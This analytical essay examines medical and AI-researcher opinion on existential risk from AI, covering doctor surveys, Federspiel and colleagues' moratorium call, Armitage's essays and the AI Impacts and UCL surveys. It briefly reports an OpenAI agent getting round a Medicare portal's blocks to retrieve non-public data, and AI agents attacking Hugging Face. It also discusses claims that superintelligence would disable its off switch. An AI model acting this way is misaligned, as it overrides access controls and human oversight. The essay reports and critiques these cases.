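The GPs could not answer "don't know", so some of the 68% who considered replacement in diagnosis unlikely may have had no firm opinion. The question was also about ability, so a GP who thought that a machine could one day diagnose patients well, but that nobody would allow it to, should have answered "likely".

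### Psychiatrists in 2019

Doctors can expect machines to take over central parts of their work and still expect to keep their jobs. Psychiatric Times' *What Psychiatrists Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports on a 2019 survey of 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries, which Charlotte Blease also worked on. In it, 54% thought technology was likely to replace doctors in synthesising patient information to reach a diagnosis, and 75% thought the same of documentation. Only 4% thought it would make their own jobs obsolete. At least half therefore thought technology was likely to take over this diagnostic work but did not think it would make their jobs obsolete.

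Most respondents thought that technology was unlikely to replace doctors in examining a patient's mental state (67%), assessing the risk of violence (58%) or deciding whether somebody needed to go to hospital (55%). They were less certain than the GPs about empathy, where 17% thought replacement was likely. About half expected AI to transform their work significantly.

### From forecasts to daily use

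The 2018 and 2019 surveys record what doctors expected before they could try a chatbot for themselves, and doctors may well answer differently today. The share of UK GPs using generative AI in their practices rose from 20% in February 2024 to 25% in January 2025, according to *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*. Of those users, 35% produced documentation with it after appointments and 27% (about 7% of all the GPs surveyed) used it to suggest possible diagnoses.

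These doctors were using AI as an aid, so the figures don't show whether the forecasts of full replacement were right. In 2018, GPs expected the most from AI in documentation, but the comments about it that Blease and colleagues collected in 2025 were mixed. One GP said that an AI scribe, which listens to consultations and writes the notes, saved him an hour a day. Another put the accuracy of AI note-taking at about 90%, so somebody still has to check the notes.

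The evidence has changed more on diagnosis and empathy. The same paper cites studies in which generative AI outperformed physicians at certain diagnostic tasks, and a blinded comparison in which ChatGPT's replies were rated far higher for empathy than physicians' replies. These results don't show that AI can replace a GP because, as Blease and colleagues point out, real patients are more complicated than short written cases, and a sympathetic written reply is only one part of empathic care. One GP in their survey thought that AI would miss patients' social cues and hidden agendas. But the GPs who answered "extremely unlikely" in 2018 were judging all future technology, and results like these within seven years make such confidence hard to defend.

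GPs still disagreed in 2025. One wrote that AI could not replace "the spidey sense of a GP", while another would be "very surprised" if it did not completely take over the role within 15 years. Blease and colleagues did not repeat the six questions from 2018 in the comments section, so it is impossible to tell from these remarks whether the balance of opinion had shifted.

The profession's future returned as a formal question in 2026, in a survey by Blease, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption and the Future of the Primary Care Profession*. The questionnaire, *Appendix 2. Survey Questions*, offers GPs five descriptions of their profession in 20 years' time:

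- the role will be largely unchanged
- AI will reshape it significantly, but GPs will remain central to care
- AI will take over most tasks, with doctors mainly providing oversight
- AI will largely replace GPs
- unsure

GPs also say whether developments in AI would change their advice to somebody considering the career.

Answers to this question can't be compared directly with those from 2018. A GP might believe that machines will soon be able to do all six tasks, but that patients and the law will require a human doctor. In 2018 she would have answered "likely" six times, which would have suggested that she expected GPs to be replaced. In 2026 she would probably choose the answer in which GPs remain central, although her opinion hasn't changed. Even the most drastic of the five answers describes only a change in who looks after patients. A GP who expected AI to cause a catastrophe within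 20 years could say so only in the box for further comments.

### How doubts about replacement bear on existential risk

The standard argument for existential risk starts from the premise that AI systems will become more capable than people. Doctors who doubt that AI will replace them are partly doubting this premise. Diagnosis and treatment planning are intellectual work, so a GP who thinks no future technology is likely to do either as well as an average colleague has good reason to doubt that AGI will ever exist.

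This doubt lowers the final estimate in proportion. If the doctor whose chances for the four steps multiplied to 5% cut the first from 80% to 16%, her estimate would fall to 1%, even though her views on misalignment and loss of control hadn't changed.

It is unclear how much weight her opinion deserves. Doctors know better than most AI researchers what a diagnosis involves, but that knowledge isn't enough to predict how fast AI will improve. Many also have little experience with it. In the January 2025 survey, 75% of GPs had not used generative AI in their practices, and 95% reported no professional training in it, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025).

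Doubts about empathy matter much less than doubts about diagnosis, because a system can be dangerous without empathy. An AI that surpassed the best human scientists at research but couldn't comfort a grieving relative would fail the 2018 test for replacing a GP, yet it would count as AGI under the definition Field gave his respondents.

Some doctors may also expect to keep their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that as long as people demand accountability, they will demand human doctors. Patients seem to agree. In an American survey reported in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026), only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. Such preferences and laws could protect the medical profession however capable AI became, but they would do little about a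 dangerous system outside medicine. For example, a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription doesn't restrict what an AI company runs in its own data centre.

Misuse doesn't require AI that can replace doctors either, since a system could help develop a biological weapon without being able to do a GP's job. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* discusses the fear of obsolescence separately from catastrophic risk, and considers it more plausible that a malicious person would use AI to develop a lethal biological threat than that AI would become self-aware and more intelligent than people.

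A doctor can therefore take the risk of extinction seriously and still feel sure that doctors are irreplaceable. In *Ten top tips on GP-AI (a pro-human provocation)*, Rughani (2026), a retired GP from Sheffield, predicts that AI will never replace GPs, "assuming that AI does not result in humanity's extinction". A doctor can also expect to be replaced without expecting extinction. The GP who expected AI to take over his role within 15 years may have thought it would work safely and follow instructions, in which case he accepted only the first step of the argument.

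## Doctors who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival

A few doctors have written about AI's threat to human survival, which surveys of their colleagues leave out. In one widely reported example, Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* in BMJ Global Health on 9 May 2023, three weeks before the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. The paper's five authors included Ruth Mitchell, a neurosurgeon; David McCoy of the United Nations University's International Institute for Global Health; and a consultant on human rights and international security.

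The article was peer reviewed, but its publisher, BMJ Group, classes it as analysis and opinion in the press release *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*. Its five authors are evidence that some people in medicine make this argument, but not of how many doctors accept it.

### Three threats from narrow AI

Federspiel and colleagues first describe three ways that narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) could damage health on a large scale.

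One threat is the use of AI to control and manipulate people. AI can sort and analyse huge collections of personal data, which helps campaigns influence people and governments watch them. The paper cites elections in Kenya, the United States and France, and says that at least 75 countries besides China have been expanding AI surveillance. It warns that deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, could add to this threat by destroying trust and driving conflict, which would affect public health.

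Another threat is lethal autonomous weapons, which can find, select and attack human targets without supervision. Manufacturers could fit them to small drones and produce them cheaply in large numbers. Advisory Board's *Is AI an 'existential threat to humanity'?* (2023) quotes the paper's description of them as a "new weapon of mass destruction" that can also kill selectively.

The last threat is the loss of work. The authors cite estimates that AI will eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, they say unemployment is strongly associated with harmful drinking, drug use, depression and the risk of suicide. The health evidence is stronger for this threat than for the others, but it comes from societies where most adults work and losing a job means losing income and status. The authors concede that nobody knows how people would react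 to a world where work was unavailable or unnecessary.

Manipulation and autonomous weapons are forms of misuse, and mass unemployment can happen without anyone intending harm. A doctor could accept that all three are threats and still doubt that AI will ever escape human control.

### The separate argument about AGI

The paper then gives a short version of the standard argument that self-improving AGI could pose an existential threat. People are trying to build machines "vastly more intelligent and powerful than ourselves", and such machines might harm or subjugate humans, deliberately or not. Connections to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons would give them the means. Advisory Board's summary adds that AGI could in theory learn to bypass the limits people set and develop its own purposes.

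They conclude that this possibility "is real and has to be considered". Somebody who put the chance of extinction at 1% could accept that claim, but the demand that follows from it goes much further.

### What the moratorium covered

The Taipei Times quotes Federspiel and colleagues asking for "a moratorium on the development of self-improving artificial general intelligence" until effective regulation was in place. This moratorium would not have stopped a company from developing software to read X-rays or a hospital from buying it. In their abstract, they separately ask governments to prohibit "certain types and applications of AI", which would not cover all AI either.

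Several press accounts described the moratorium as much broader than it was. BMJ Group's own headline announced a call to halt "AI R&D". Kennedy's *Artificial Intelligence May Be 'Threat' to Human Health, Experts Warn* said the authors wanted research into both AI and AGI to stop. Firstpost's *Threat To Humanity* reported a call for a "ban on AI" and presented the three threats from narrow AI as ways to annihilate humanity, although the authors describe them as threats to health. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) called the article an open letter in its headline, which wrongly suggests a petition. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ* reported the moratorium's scope correctly.

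McCoy's own comments may have added to the confusion. Advisory Board quotes him as saying that "a moratorium is needed" until there are adequate safeguards, without specifying AGI. It also quotes him as saying that it is "far from clear" that the benefits of AI in medicine outweigh the harms. That second remark is about software doctors already use, and it goes further than calling for a moratorium on AGI.

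Even the correct version would be hard to apply, because a regulator would have to decide when a system counts as self-improving. Suppose a company's model writes most of the code for its successor while engineers choose the goals and approve each change. The company could attribute the improvement to its staff even if the regulator considered the model self-improving. A moratorium needs a rule for such cases because companies will otherwise make their own.

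### Why they call it a medical matter

Federspiel and colleagues rely on the idea of social determinants of health, the conditions outside the clinic that make people ill or keep them well, such as income, work, safety and political stability. The idea dates back at least to the nineteenth century, when Rudolf Virchow, a German pathologist and parliamentarian, called politics "nothing but medicine on a large scale". If unemployment raises the risk of suicide, a doctor has a professional reason to care about what causes unemployment.

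Not everyone accepts that doctors should act on such reasons. In 2018 the National Rifle Association told American physicians to "stay in their lane" on gun violence, and doctors who treated gunshot wounds replied that this was their lane. Their reply was convincing because they had firsthand experience of the harm, which no doctor has with AGI.

The case for a moratorium on AGI therefore also relies on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it will happen. Medicine already works this way with new drugs. A manufacturer has to provide evidence that a drug is safe before selling it, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. A moratorium would similarly put the burden of proof on AGI developers.

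The comparison is imperfect because a drug trial begins with a few volunteers, so a mistake harms only a few people, while a failed AGI trial could harm everyone if the warnings about AGI are correct. A drug trial also ends with data that show whether the drug is safe, but there is no agreed test for whether an AGI is safe. Without one, a temporary moratorium could become permanent.

### How far the nuclear precedent holds

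The authors' model for this kind of action is International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Mitchell chaired its board, and Carlos Umaña, another of the five authors, was its co-president. American and Soviet physicians founded the organisation in 1980, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. IPPNW takes credit for turning a military and political issue into a health concern.

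The American cardiologist Bernard Lown, one of the organisation's founders, told Harvard Medicine (2018) that he had left a talk on nuclear war convinced that "sudden nuclear death was even more important than sudden cardiac death". Mikhail Gorbachev praised the organisation's influence on world opinion. His praise shows that he had listened to the doctors, but not how much they changed, since many other things were pushing both governments towards arms control.

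The doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons could describe what they feared in detail. They had records of burns, blast injuries and radiation sickness from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and physicists could calculate how much more damage a larger bomb would do. A doctor could therefore estimate how many burns patients there would be in a particular city, compare that with the number of hospital beds and conclude that treatment would be hopeless. This made doctors the right people to argue that prevention was the only option.

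Doctors who warned that nuclear war might end humanity also had to extrapolate, because nobody had seen a full-scale nuclear war and their claim went well beyond the evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But they were extrapolating from a weapon that existed and injuries that colleagues had treated. There are no casualties from misaligned AGI to extrapolate from, and the disputed question is how a future machine would behave, which medical training does not cover.

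The precedent fits some AI dangers better than others. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, doctors would know much about the effects, because they have treated patients in natural pandemics and seen hospitals run out of staff and beds. Autonomous weapons would cause wounds that surgeons recognise. Doctors have to rely more on computer scientists as scenarios move away from these examples and towards a machine that acts against everyone's wishes.

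The two campaigns also differ in what people would have to give up. AGI might speed up the search for treatments, whereas medicine would lose nothing if nuclear weapons were abolished.

IPPNW has taken a narrower position on AI than its two leaders did in 2023. Its *Nuclear Weapons and AI* calls on nuclear states to keep AI out of the command and control of their weapons, because a machine, or an official rushed by one, might launch missiles after a false alarm. It also rejects nuclear power as an answer to AI's demand for energy. Neither position concerns AGI or superintelligence. A working group set up at IPPNW's congress in Nagasaki in October 2025 coordinates this work.

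### Armitage's case to his colleagues

In a May 2025 essay for BJGP Life, Armitage makes a bolder argument than Federspiel and colleagues. He writes that the superintelligence he expects AGI to become would "almost certainly" disable its own off switch. He thinks people would probably be unable to reverse the behaviour of misaligned systems once those systems had enough autonomy. He says the systems might then cause human extinction by killing people deliberately, by taking the resources people need, or as a side effect of something else.

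He also gives medical examples of misalignment. An AGI told to improve maternal health might forcibly sterilise women, since women who can't become pregnant can't die in childbirth. One told to control infectious disease might quarantine everybody.

As Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies, a system could know what people want without having that as its goal, so the objection that any system clever enough to do this would know that nobody wanted it doesn't refute Armitage's examples. The examples are weaker in assuming that AGI would control hospitals or governments, since a system can't sterilise a population by recommending it. "Almost certainly" is also far stronger than the evidence about shutdown supports, because the formal work and laboratory experiments so far suggest only that some systems may tend to protect their goals.

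Armitage exaggerated when he complained that health professionals had paid AGI "almost no regard". His reference list omits the article by Federspiel and colleagues, which had received international press coverage two years earlier. Faerron Guzmán (2024) had also written about existential risks from AI for a public health journal, in *Global health in the age of AI*. The longer version of Armitage's paper, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025), says more carefully that "very little" has appeared in the medical literature, which seems fair.

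The longer article also proposes a coalition, modelled on IPPNW, that would study how automation affects mental health, assess the biological threats that AGI might increase, and explain the risks to politicians and the public. Armitage concedes that AI risks are less "visceral" than nuclear explosions. The bigger difference is that the evidence for AGI's dangers is weaker, and describing AGI more vividly would not strengthen it.

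In October 2026 he and two other physicians began an essay for Physicians for AI Safety, a group that Armitage co-founded, with an actual incident. On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending in Australia ran into repeated blocks on a Medicare statistics portal. It found ways around them, retrieved non-public information and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, by email to a public inbox. The authorities don't believe that the agent accessed any personal information.

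This incident from a health system is better evidence than a thought experiment. An AI agent with a harmless task treated a security barrier as an obstacle, roughly as expected under the third step of the standard argument. But as far as the essay reports, the agent did not resist correction or try to avoid shutdown, and no patient was harmed. The incident shows that such systems can overstep their limits, and the company took about two months to notice. The conclusion that AI could cause human extinction still depends on every other step of the argument.

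### Human extinction in a journal of medical ethics

The August 2025 issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics, *Existential Health Care Ethics*, is about whether doctors have a special duty to help humanity survive. Its articles cover nuclear war, infectious disease, environmental threats and a proposed specialty called "extinction medicine", but none has AI in its title. The journal belongs to the AMA, but according to a disclaimer the contributors' views are not necessarily the association's, so the issue is not a statement of AMA policy.

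In one article, the medical student Devin Kellis and the philosopher Émile Torres use a thought experiment that also bears on AI. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. Kellis and Torres ask whether the catastrophe in World B is worse.

The equivalence view, as Kellis and Torres call it, holds that the catastrophe in World B is no worse than the other one, because both kill the same number of people and nobody remains in World B to suffer from humanity's absence. The further-loss view holds that World B is far worse because it also loses every future life, discovery and work of art. Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, is a version of this view. It could imply that many health workers should stop treating patients and work on humanity's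 survival instead.

A doctor who thinks that a misaligned AGI might kill 8 billion people has a reason to prevent it on either view. The dispute matters when money is short, because the equivalence view treats a small chance of extinction like any other cause of death, while the further-loss view can justify spending almost everything on preventing it.

Like Armitage, Kellis (2025) says in his introduction to the issue that health professionals should use their moral authority against global threats. But he distrusts the people who now dominate discussion of extinction. He argues that IPPNW wanted to protect vulnerable people alive today, whereas some longtermists want to create a future of enhanced "posthumans", and that some of their projects perpetuate inequality and eugenics. His criticism of these people's motives and projects has no bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous, but it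 may help explain why a doctor who campaigns against nuclear weapons might refuse to join a campaign about AI.

### Replies and objections

Direct rebuttals from clinicians are hard to find. Some responses were approving, including a post on the blog of ICMDA, an international association of Christian doctors and dentists, that repeats the three threats and the warning about AGI. Faerron Guzmán accepts that AI carries existential risks but, unlike Federspiel and colleagues, concludes that the global health community should help develop AI and steer it towards health equity. A post on the BMJ's blog site raises the familiar worry that talk of annihilation makes present harms look trivial.

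The most serious objection to these doctors' argument is that it lacks evidence and that acting on it could do harm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Doctors hold treatments to this standard. If they campaign on a claim that no trial or observation could refute, they use up trust they earned by being careful about evidence. Delaying a technology that might cure diseases also puts lives at risk.

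Federspiel and colleagues argue that the "window of opportunity" to prevent serious harm is closing. They would object to waiting for proof, because the proof would be a catastrophe. Armitage adds that doctors are used to weighing innovation against safety under uncertainty, and that they would work with AI researchers, not replace them.

The disagreement depends on whether a moratorium on AGI would save more lives by lowering the risk of extinction than would be lost by delaying treatments. As a rough calculation, suppose a two-year moratorium delays treatments that would have saved a million people a year, so 2 million people die. With 8 billion people alive, the moratorium saves more lives than are lost, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points (2 million divided by 8 billion). A doctor who put that chance at only 1% should therefore support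 the moratorium if she expected it to remove more than a fortieth of the risk. She needn't be a longtermist, because the calculation counts only people alive today.

But the benefit depends entirely on the moratorium working. If cautious developers stopped and reckless ones carried on, the moratorium could increase the risk, and the 2 million deaths would bring no benefit. Federspiel and colleagues see this problem, so they call for international agreement and warn against an arms race. Explaining how to reach such an agreement would strengthen their case more than a higher estimate of the danger would.

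### What medical bodies have said

No major medical association appears to have issued a statement on AGI or human extinction in 2025 or 2026. The World Medical Association (2019) adopted a policy in Tbilisi on AI in healthcare, which says that these systems augment the care physicians provide and do not replace it. On 1 October 2026 six American bodies, including the AMA and the American College of Surgeons, issued a joint declaration, also on AI in healthcare, which the American College of Physicians published as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026).

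That declaration is easy to confuse with the one-sentence statement of Physicians for AI Safety, which launched in September 2026. Its signatories ask the world to prioritise preventing "severe harm from AI", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Armitage's letter inviting a doctor to sign was published in a blog post, which says that six prominent physician organisations had joined in making the statement. That claim is not in the letter, and the post, which appeared three days after the joint declaration, probably confuses the declaration with the statement. Armitage does name one prominent signatory, Ira Helfand, a former president of IPPNW.

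The sentence closely follows the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement but has "severe harm" in place of "the risk of extinction". A doctor could sign it because she fears superintelligence or because she expects faulty software to misdiagnose thousands of patients. The broader wording should attract more signatures, but each one will be weaker evidence of concern about existential risk.

The clearest endorsement of this view from mainstream medicine comes from a commission that the medical journal The Lancet set up to study threats to health in this century. *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that the commission identified 17 threats and considered only two capable of causing human extinction: nuclear war, and advanced AI that people use maliciously or cannot control. The commission's AI scenarios include biological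 weapons, catastrophic failures of autonomous weapons and a permanent loss of oversight over superintelligence.

The commission also estimated how many years of healthy life the world could save by dealing with each threat. Its estimates were 23.1 billion for obesity and 10.4 billion for malicious AI. If 8 billion people died and each lost 40 healthy years, the total would be 320 billion, about thirty times the figure for AI. The AI figure must therefore either include extinction at a low probability or leave it out. The commission stresses how uncertain its estimates for AI are.

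## Two surveys of AI researchers that seem to disagree

Doctors who warn about AGI have to rely on computer scientists for much of their argument, so it matters how worried computer scientists are. Two large surveys seem to give opposite answers, but both results can be true because the questions were different. In one, about half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 10% or more. In the other, only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

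### AI Impacts' questions about extinction

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 people and invited them in October 2023, offering $50 for taking part. About 1,600 emails bounced. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) replied.

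At the end of the questionnaire, each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or period mentioned.

| Question | Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
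| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, with half the respondents at or below it. The means are much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities.

Nearly everyone had also answered a broader question earlier in the survey. For that question, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability for extremely bad effects was 5% and the mean was 9%.

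The often-quoted range of 38% to 51% is the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance, across all four questions. The share was 38% for the broader question and between 41% and 51% for the other three. The 51% must come from the control question, since no other question had a median as high as 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart give the same range in a peer-reviewed version of the paper.

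The answers are too inconsistent to be precise estimates. The control question produced higher figures than the general one, when it should have produced lower ones, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and misuse is another. If the two groups of respondents held the same views, a gap this large between the means would arise by chance less than 1 time in 100. Perhaps the mention of control brought a vivid scenario to mind. Some people may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humanity had already lost control.

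The broader question has a similar problem. Assuming that machines will surpass people at everything should normally make extinction seem at least as likely as it would without that assumption. Yet the mean was 9% with the assumption and 16.2% for the general question, which doesn't include it. Dividing 100% among good and bad outcomes may have reminded respondents how many other outcomes were possible.

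Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the researchers considered good outcomes from such machines more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### The edition of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 of them in the analysis after removing those it had invited by mistake.

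The median answer to the general question was 10%, twice the 2023 median, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

The doubled median makes the change look bigger than it was. People usually answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%, so the median is 5%. If just two of them switch to 10%, the median doubles. The mean is a better guide here, and it rose by only about two percentage points. Even that could be partly due to a difference in who replied, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

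Researchers also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. In 2023 their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and in late 2024 by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every human occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is more evidence that the answers depend heavily on wording.

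Respondents disagreed about slowing AI down, despite worry about extinction. Portfolio reports that 34% would feel most optimistic if AI progress were slower over the next five years, 34% if it were faster, and 29% if it stayed at its current speed.

These answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They also predate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*), so opinion may have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an option, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

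### Objections to the framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to those that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist, which some researchers doubt. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

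The assumption appears only in the broader question, which produced the lowest figures, so it can't directly explain the highest ones. It may have affected them indirectly, since respondents had already imagined such machines when they reached the questions about extinction.

Dietterich is partly right that almost any result would have sounded alarming. A median of 1% would also have made headlines, because a 1% chance of extinction is terrible. But respondents could have answered 0%, and if most had, the survey would have been good evidence that the field was unconcerned.

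Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. The control question does include a broad mechanism, loss of control, but the general question includes none, so it also covers misuse.

Other answers suggest that many respondents were not thinking of a power-seeking machine. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. A researcher who thinks this behaviour is unlikely could still worry about misuse, or about people voluntarily handing control to AI.

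Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding. Some of it comes from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. This funding is a good reason to examine the questions closely, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

### Grace's reply on method

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers her critics in *FAQ* (2025). Much of her reply concerns self-selection.

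The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people would not have expected questions about extinction. Few can have quit in protest at those questions, since 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out had been less worried than everyone who stayed, the median would still have been 5%. Professional AI safety researchers were probably more likely to reply, but only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

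Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about that subject only "a little" or "very little", whose median was also 5%. People who have thought so little about superhuman machines are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they fear them, so a higher response rate among worried researchers does not explain the median.

However, this result also casts doubt on how carefully people answered. If those who had hardly considered the question gave the same median as everyone else, some of them may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows". An experiment on college graduates, cited by Grace and colleagues, supports this suspicion. When participants were first given examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", their estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

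Grace replies that a person who believes the chance is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The second point is more persuasive, because those researchers have probably compared AI risk with other unlikely disasters.

Some researchers did refuse for reasons related to their opinions, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harmful consequences of such research, among other reasons. One concern was that long-term risks would get attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Refusals like these would leave respondents who are more worried than the field as a whole, but 12 explanations are too few to show by how much.

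Grace accepts that the probabilities are rough guesses, but thinks they are still useful because they refute the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. They are easily good enough for that, since the claim would be false even if the real median were 1%. Dietterich wants a careful analysis of each risk, and he is right that a survey of opinions can't supply it.

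### University College London's open question

Researchers at University College London (UCL) thought that asking for probabilities hid the variety of opinion in the field, so for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) they let respondents describe their concerns in their own words. The team invited 99,516 people, picked at random from those who had written AI papers in a large online preprint repository. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, between the two most recent AI Impacts surveys, so changes in opinion over time are unlikely to explain the difference in results.

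O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, counting all 7,595 people who started it. Of those invited, 5,318 (5.3%) finished, and the analysis covers the 4,260 (4.3%) who had also ticked a consent box. AI Impacts' 15% response rate also includes people who didn't finish, but 14% reached the last question, more than twice the UCL survey's completion rate.

The open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The UCL team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, including one for answers that fitted nowhere else. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

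| Category | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 |
| Misuse | 9.9% | 368 |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 327 |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | 264 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 74 |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 |

The answer counts are calculated from the percentages. The table leaves out most of the categories. On the full list, existential risk came sixteenth, just behind worries about "black box" systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. "Malicious use" means deliberate harm, while "misuse" covers incorrect or inappropriate use.

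### What counts as an existential worry

The 3.4% depends on how the UCL team divided its categories. They put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category from existential risk, although AI Impacts' questions treat permanent and severe disempowerment as equivalent to extinction. Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment to existential risk gives 10.4%, almost the same as malicious use.

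That sum counts people more than once if their answers went into several of these categories. For example, the team could have filed "we will lose control of AI and it will wipe us out" under existential risk as well as alignment and control. The share who gave at least one such answer must be between 4.0%, the share in the largest of the four categories, and 10.4%.

The true figure may be near the top of this range, judging by how little the misuse categories overlap. The percentages for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. With the same amount of overlap, the four categories about advanced AI would combine to between 9% and 10%. But fears about misalignment, loss of control and extinction are closely connected, so more of these answers may have been counted in several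 categories.

Some answers in the wider group weren't about existential risk. One that the team filed under advanced AI was "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which doesn't express a worry. A researcher concerned about alignment might be thinking of software that rejects good job applicants. But somebody who feared that terrorists would wipe out humanity with an AI-designed virus might be in the malicious use category. So the 3.4% is best read as the share who explicitly named an existential danger, and the share who had one in mind could be higher.

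In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges part of this problem. She writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. But her article still answers the question "What worries AI researchers?" with "Not human extinction", which is too strong, because the survey shows only that extinction is rarely their greatest worry.

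### Belief in AGI and worry about it

In the same survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, so respondents may have had very different systems in mind. Those who disagreed may still think AGI is likely, since someone who puts its chance at 80% should disagree that it is inevitable.

Among researchers who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. This pattern fits the standard argument for existential risk, which starts from the premise that AI will surpass people.

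But doubts about AGI can't be the main reason so few researchers named existential risk, because even among those who considered AGI inevitable, about 95% named something else. Those who considered AGI inevitable were also more likely than other researchers to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey can't show whether belief in AGI causes worry, because some researchers may have become worried first, read more about the subject, and then concluded that AGI was coming.

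O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. That conclusion fits poorly with the 51% who expect AGI.

### How 100 researchers could produce both results

Imagine that 100 researchers take both surveys and answer as follows.

| Researchers | Chance each gives to extinction or similar disempowerment | Greatest worry about AI |
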